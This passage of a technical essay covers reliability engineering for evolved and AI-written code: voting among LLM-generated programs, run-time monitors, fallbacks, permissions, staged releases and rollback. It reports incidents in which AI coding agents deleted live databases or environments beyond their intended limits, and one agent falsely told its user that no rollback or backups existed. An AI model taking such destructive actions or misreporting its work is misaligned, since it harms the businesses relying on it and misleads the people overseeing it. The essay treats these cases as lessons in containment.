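Some students had made the same mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one program checked for only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson conclude only that voting may help less than the theory predicts, and they don't blame the specification.

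Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected. In the most common fault, a program calculated the circle through three points when it needed the smallest circle containing them.

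Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one very poor program accounts for more than half of the 387, and without it the single-program average would be 173. The worst group failed on 419 tests, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. So voting removed the effects of an unusually bad program but often kept a mistake that several programs shared.

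Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems and twelve language models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. That share was 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Programs were also more likely to fail together on unusual inputs, where a vote is most needed. Asking the models for unconventional solutions made almost no difference.

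For voting among evolved programs to be useful, engineers should run separate searches with different models and starting programs, then measure how often the winning programs fail on the same inputs.

Checks meant to be independent can also share faults. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two checks on a satellite catalogue that both imported the same table of constants. When a constant was wrong, both checks were wrong in the same way. A monitor should therefore not import its limits from the program it monitors.

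### Wrong models and faulty sensors

Run-time protection for a machine depends on an accurate model of that machine. On a wet road, the car in the earlier example might brake at only 3 m/s², so it would have to start braking 70 metres from the obstacle. A monitor that still assumed 5 m/s² would switch at 42.8 metres, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 12 m/s.

*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports a similar failure. When the researchers removed the part of a vehicle's filter that accounted for tyre grip, the filter could output turns that the tyres couldn't make. The vehicle left the region the filter was supposed to keep it in, even though the filter was still correcting commands. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that shields built from estimated probabilities can also be unsafe if they ignore the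 uncertainty in those estimates. Engineers can guard against this by assuming the worst plausible conditions, such as a wet road, but the safeguard will then intervene earlier.

The monitor also needs a margin for sensor errors. If the car's distance reading can be 3 metres too high, the monitor must switch 3 metres earlier. In one of Agarwal's tests with a moving object, the arm disturbed the object in 22.4% of episodes when the filter located it with cameras, and in 18.4% when the filter had its exact shape and position. Better sensing would have prevented only some of these failures. In six of 624 episodes, the filter protected the wrong object because a language model had misidentified the one to avoid.

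Software cannot solve some sensor problems. Suppose two situations require different actions but produce identical sensor readings. Wan and colleagues prove that if a check permits useful action 90% of the time in one situation, it must permit an unsafe action at least 90% of the time in the other. Designers must then use a better sensor or accept that the system will often stop when it could safely have continued.

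### Needless switching and untested fallbacks

A cautious monitor may take over when nothing is wrong. If it checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks, it will interrupt a car about once every 28 hours of driving. Sudden braking is itself dangerous in traffic. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes designs in which the two controllers share information so that the monitor switches less often.

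Rapid switching between the two controllers can also make a machine unstable, even if each is stable on its own. Nesti and colleagues suggest using different limits for leaving and resuming normal operation, or blending the controllers' commands. In the car example, the monitor might switch to braking when the gap falls to 42.8 metres and return control only when it exceeds 60 metres.

A fallback that rarely runs may stop working without anyone noticing. For example, someone might change a data format and update only the evolved program. Engineers can guard against this by regularly sending some real work to the fallback. They should also test it on the inputs that make the evolved program fail, in case the two share a bug.

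The fallback may also be too slow. Suppose an evolved kernel is ten times faster than the baseline it falls back to, and a company buys only enough chips to run the evolved version. If 5% of requests go to the baseline, the compute needed rises by 45%. If a fault sends every request to the baseline, the service needs ten times as many chips. A fallback therefore needs spare capacity or a rule for which requests to drop.

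### Tasks with no safe state

Fallbacks are simplest when stopping is safe. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red whenever the programs disagreed. The Airbus A310 used a similar comparison for its wing flaps, and the system disconnected if its two programs disagreed. The aircraft had to keep flying, so disconnecting was safe only because the pilots could still land using backup procedures.

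Even a stationary robot may not be safe if things around it are moving. Kim simulated a robot among 20 moving obstacles and found that a barrier filter reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 19.4% to 10.8%. Some of the remaining collisions probably happened because avoiding one obstacle brought the robot too close to another, leaving no command that satisfied the filter.

Engineers have to decide in advance what the system does when a filter finds no safe command. Agarwal's filter carries out the policy's original command, so the arm loses its protection when it may need it most. A better design would switch to a fallback before the safe commands run out, as Simplex does. For an aircraft, the fallback has to be able to fly and land the plane.

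Switching to a fallback can't undo some actions, such as the clean-up routine's deletions, so the system has to check each of these actions before allowing it.

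## Limiting damage when evolved or AI-written code is deployed

Run-time checks cover the answers an evolved program gives, but the program can also do damage through the files, networks and services it can reach. Engineers limit this damage by controlling the environment the code runs in and how they release it. Companies have published little about evolved code that failed after deployment, so most of the evidence comes from accidents with conventional software and with AI coding agents, which write code and run commands on their own. The same limits protect against faulty evolved code because they work regardless of who or what wrote the code.

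### What the code can reach

Isolation means running the code in a container or virtual machine that holds only the files it needs and has no network connection unless the task requires one. The evaluator also isolates programs this way during the search, but once deployed, a program has to exchange data with other systems. Engineers often weaken the isolation for convenience, for example by sharing a folder that also contains passwords. Flaws in the software that enforces isolation have also let programs break out, so isolation should never be the only limit.

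Permissions determine what the code can do through its remaining connections. A program identifies itself to other services with a token, a long secret string, and each service checks which operations the token allows. For example, a scheduler needs to read a list of jobs and write a schedule. If its token allows only those two operations, a faulty scheduler can't delete the list. The usual failure is that a token allows more than its owner realises.

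In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in a test environment for PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses, when its login details didn't match. According to a blog post on bubbles.town, the agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, using a token it had found in an unrelated file. The token was created for adding and removing web domains, but it could also be used to delete live data without confirmation.

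An AI coding agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds. The deletion also destroyed the volume's backups, because the cloud provider, Railway, stored them in the same place as the data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Railway first indicated that it couldn't recover the data, but Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later restored it, apparently in full, and made wider use of a 48-hour delay before deletions become final. A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the accident, and separate backups would have limited it to an interruption, with no doubt about recovery.

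Amazon's cloud division had a milder accident in December 2025. The Financial Times, as summarised by Reuters, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a system used by customers, and that the system was down for 13 hours after Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blames a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), not AI, and argues that any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the interruption affected one cost-reporting service in one of its 39 regions.

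The two sides disagree about blame, but Amazon said in a statement quoted by The Decoder that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion whether Kiro or a person had attempted it.

### Test data, backups and approvals

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an AI agent from the coding platform Replit when it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). A freeze was supposed to prevent all changes at the time. Lemkin writes on his site, SaaStr, that he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. But the agent still had direct access to the database, so the freeze was effectively just an instruction.

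Separating test and production data limits damage because code under development connects to its own database and can damage only that one. At the time of the deletion, Replit used a single database for previews, testing and production. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible", and the company now uses separate databases. According to Replit, programs in development and production both look up their database under the name `DATABASE_URL`, which has a different address in each environment. Developers therefore don't have to remember to switch databases before running a test.

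Separation fails if someone leaves a production token where test code can find it, as happened at PocketOS. Test data can also end up in live use. In October 2011, the US trading firm Knight Capital ran a weekend recovery drill with test data, and on Monday morning one of its desks was still using that data to quote prices. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) puts the loss at nearly $7.5 million.

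Backups limit the loss to whatever has changed since the last copy. The program must not have permission to change or delete them. Engineers also have to test them by restoring one to a spare machine, because a backup can be incomplete or unreadable for months before anyone tries to use it. The test also shows people how to restore the data and how long it takes. Lemkin's agent wrote that no rollback was possible and that there were no backups, but it was wrong, and he recovered the data himself. The app was only a demonstration, but heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that he lost around 100 hours of work.

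Engineers can require a person's approval for actions that nobody can undo. It is safest to give the permission to delete to a separate service, which carries out the program's requests only after someone has approved them. If the program itself holds the permission and is only required to get approval first, a bug or a changed setting can let it delete without approval. Kiro, for example, requests authorisation by default, but that did not prevent the December outage.

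People also approve requests without understanding them. In *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026), Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI, says that the person approving an AI-suggested patch sees "a recommendation, not the systems it touches". A useful request would state the exact effect, such as how many records the program will delete and whether each has a second copy.

A delay like Railway's is often better than an approval because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment in the moment. An evolved clean-up routine could move records to a holding area, and a separate program could delete them 48 hours later. This safeguard fails only if nobody notices a mistake within those 48 hours, or if the routine can also empty the holding area.

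### A worked example of staged release

For a staged release, a router splits the requests between the old and new versions so that engineers can compare the results.

Suppose a service handles 1,000 requests a second, and a new version has a fault that would cost $100,000 a minute if that version handled every request. The fault first appears after the new version has processed 30,000 requests. This is realistic for a fault that affects one request in 10,000, since the rule of three gives it a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 30,000 requests. Engineers then need another 20 minutes to remove the new version.

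Let *s* be the share of requests that the new version handles, *C* the cost per minute at full use, *n* the number of requests needed to reveal the fault, *R* the number of requests per minute and *D* the removal delay. The new version needs *n*/(*sR*) minutes to reveal the fault, and it costs *sC* a minute until engineers have removed it:

$$\text{loss} = sC\left(\frac{n}{sR} + D\right) = C\left(\frac{n}{R} + sD\right)$$

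| Share of requests | Time until the fault shows | Loss until then | Loss during removal | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 seconds | $50,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,050,000 |
| 10% | 5 minutes | $50,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| 1% | 50 minutes | $50,000 | $20,000 | $70,000 |
| 0.1% | 8 hours 20 minutes | $50,000 | $2,000 | $52,000 |

A staged release reduces damage only during the 20 minutes it takes engineers to remove the fault, when a 1% release does a hundredth of the damage of a full release. It doesn't reduce the loss before the fault shows, because the same 30,000 requests have to go through the faulty code whatever the size of the release.

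Automatic rollback shortens that delay. The release system compares the error rates of the two versions and returns all requests to the old one if the new one has a higher rate. If this takes one minute instead of 20, a full release loses $150,000 and a 10% release loses $60,000. The 10% release with automatic rollback is therefore cheaper than the 1% release without it, and it reveals the fault ten times sooner.

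Staged releases most often fail to limit damage because engineers end a stage too early. If they go from 1% to full use after 30 minutes, the new version has processed only 18,000 requests. The fault appears 12 seconds later, when the new version is handling every request, and the loss is still $2.05 million. Going to 10% first would have limited the loss to $250,000.

The release system must also measure each version separately. During a 1% release, a fault that affects one in 10,000 of the new version's requests affects only one in a million requests overall, too few to notice in a combined error rate.

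The calculation assumes that damage is proportional to the share of requests, which isn't always true. A cache policy that keeps every token could take memory from other programs on the same machine. A clean-up routine that handles 1% of the records could still delete irreplaceable data.

### Faults that a small release cannot reveal

Some faults depend on how much work the program gets. If an evolved scheduler's planning time grows with the square of the number of jobs, giving it 1% of the jobs cuts that time to one ten-thousandth, so it will look fast. A safer first stage would give it all the jobs in one large cluster. A short release can also miss faults that appear only at the end of the month, use up memory over several weeks, or affect only one unusual customer.

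In November 2026, a software flaw took down much of Microsoft 365 for almost a day. Microsoft had introduced the flaw in July, in an update to the servers that connect users to its email and other services. The update passed its load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). Under heavy load, however, the flaw made parts of the software wait for each other until the server ran out of processing power and memory. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, and Microsoft had focused its load tests on weaker ones.

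Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that together triggered the failure: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the chat service Teams had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Constantin puts the missing capacity at nearly 14%, so the remaining servers had about 16% more work even before the Teams traffic arrived. When a server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the others and overloaded them too. Within two hours, more than 80% had stopped responding.

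This fault went unnoticed for three months after full release, so a 1% release was unlikely to reveal it. Load tests on the newer machines might have caught it. Microsoft's normal rollback tools couldn't quickly reverse the change either, probably because three months of other updates had followed it. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the old behaviour. Woodruff (2026) notes in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* that Microsoft has ruled out AI agents as the cause.

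### When rollback makes things worse

Rollback usually restores the code but not the data. Replit's rollback, for example, leaves the database as it is by default. If an evolved program has corrupted records or saved them in a new format, the old program will have to work with those records after the rollback.

Knight Capital's rollback failed for a related reason on 1 August 2012, in an accident that didn't involve AI. The firm had written new code for its router, which divides each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to the markets. The code was for a stock exchange programme that started that day. To switch the new code on, Knight reused a yes-or-no flag that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and did not retest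 the function.

A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth. On that server, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

While looking for the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too. Before a release, engineers should test whether the old version can still handle what the rest of the system will send it after a rollback.

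Knight had released the code in stages, adding it to a few servers a day from 27 July. But the exchange programme hadn't started yet, so Knight couldn't have used the stages to test the code on the orders it was meant for. The SEC found that a second person checking the servers could have prevented the accident. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them because Knight hadn't designed such messages as alerts.

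An automatic stop would have limited the damage even if nobody had found the fault. The unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. By the end, Knight had accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion. If those trades had come at a steady pace, the account would have passed its limit within a second.

### How often AI-written changes cause outages

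Amazon's shopping website had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026, one lasting six hours. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) cites an internal briefing note, seen by the Financial Times, about a recent trend of incidents. The note mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes" and a "high blast radius", meaning that single changes had affected much of the service. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting the note was written for.

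Amazon disputes much of this. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal page, and that none involved AI-written code. It also told Fortune (2026) that junior engineers do not need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. But Amazon acknowledges that its systems let the engineer's error have a "broader impact than it should have", so a limit on how far one change could spread was missing or too weak, whatever part AI played.

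In a survey by the debugging company Undo, 81% of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies reported an incident linked to AI coding tools within six months (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*). Undo sells tools for finding such faults, and the figure includes no comparison with code written by people, so it doesn't show whether AI-written code causes more incidents. Woodruff believes that AI tools produce code faster than developers can review it, but concedes that he can't point to an outage caused by AI-written code. The Replit and PocketOS agents did damage by running commands, which narrower permissions could have blocked without code review.

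AI also affects releases indirectly. In November 2026, several large US banks and the National Security Agency had outages, which a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked to badly installed security patches. AI models had sped up the discovery of flaws, and companies were hurrying to fix them before attackers could exploit them. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test each update fully. Releasing a patch slowly is also risky, because while it is on 1% of the service, the other 99% remains open to attack. Automatic rollback is especially valuable here because it makes larger and shorter stages safer.

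### Systems that keep evolving after release

Most evolved programs stop changing once engineers deploy them. *AUTOPOIESIS* (Jiang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps rewriting a program while it is in use. The program manages a group of GPUs that run language models. One of its two functions decides when to change the plan for dividing up the work, and the other writes the new plan.

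The system repeatedly records recent traffic and uses the recording to evolve new versions of both functions. A simulator estimates how quickly each version would have handled that traffic. If a version beats the current one, the system puts it in a shared storage area, and the live service loads it at its next monitoring step. Jiang and colleagues measured an average improvement of 34% over existing systems.

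Time limits remove candidates that run for too long, but the process for installing new code includes no staged release, rollback or human approval. This is risky because each version has been tested only on a recording of recent traffic. In one of the researchers' tests, a policy tuned for steady traffic lost 40% of its throughput when requests came in bursts. A version evolved during a quiet period could slow down in the same way if a burst arrived before its replacement was ready. The two functions only make plans, so the likely result is a slow service rather than lost data.

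A system that deploys evolved or AI-written code needs a record of every version. The record should include the code, its parent, the test results, and the language model and evaluator that produced it. Each server can report a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the code it is running, to be compared with the record. Such a check would have exposed the outdated code on Knight's eighth server before the market opened. If the program marks the data it writes with its version number, engineers can also find all the data that a faulty version wrote.

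Each new version has to pass all the tests again, including tests on the inputs that broke its ancestors, because an edit can bring back an old fault. Google Cloud's checks for evolved code also include security and compliance reviews and a check of the outside services the code calls. A system that installs its own updates would have to automate these checks or wait for people to do them.

Frequent replacement adds risk even with good tests. Suppose the service in the worked example gets a new version every hour. A 50-minute stage at 1% leaves each version only ten minutes of full use. If one version in 1,000 has a serious fault that the tests miss, the service will get about nine such versions a year. With one new version a week, it would get one about every 19 years. A new version should therefore replace the current one only if the gain is large enough to justify the risk.

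People can't carefully review a new version every hour, but they can approve the limits within which the program may change. These include which functions the search may edit, what permissions they have, how the evaluator scores them and what range of traffic the tests cover. Engineers should renew the approval whenever one of these changes, or when real traffic moves outside the tested range. They should also renew it after any serious incident, because a fault that got past the limits means at least one was inadequate.

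Small changes can also add up without breaking any rule. If each version may be up to 1% slower than its parent on some kind of request, those requests could take twice as long after 70 versions. The tests should compare each new version with the last version a person approved, as well as with its parent.
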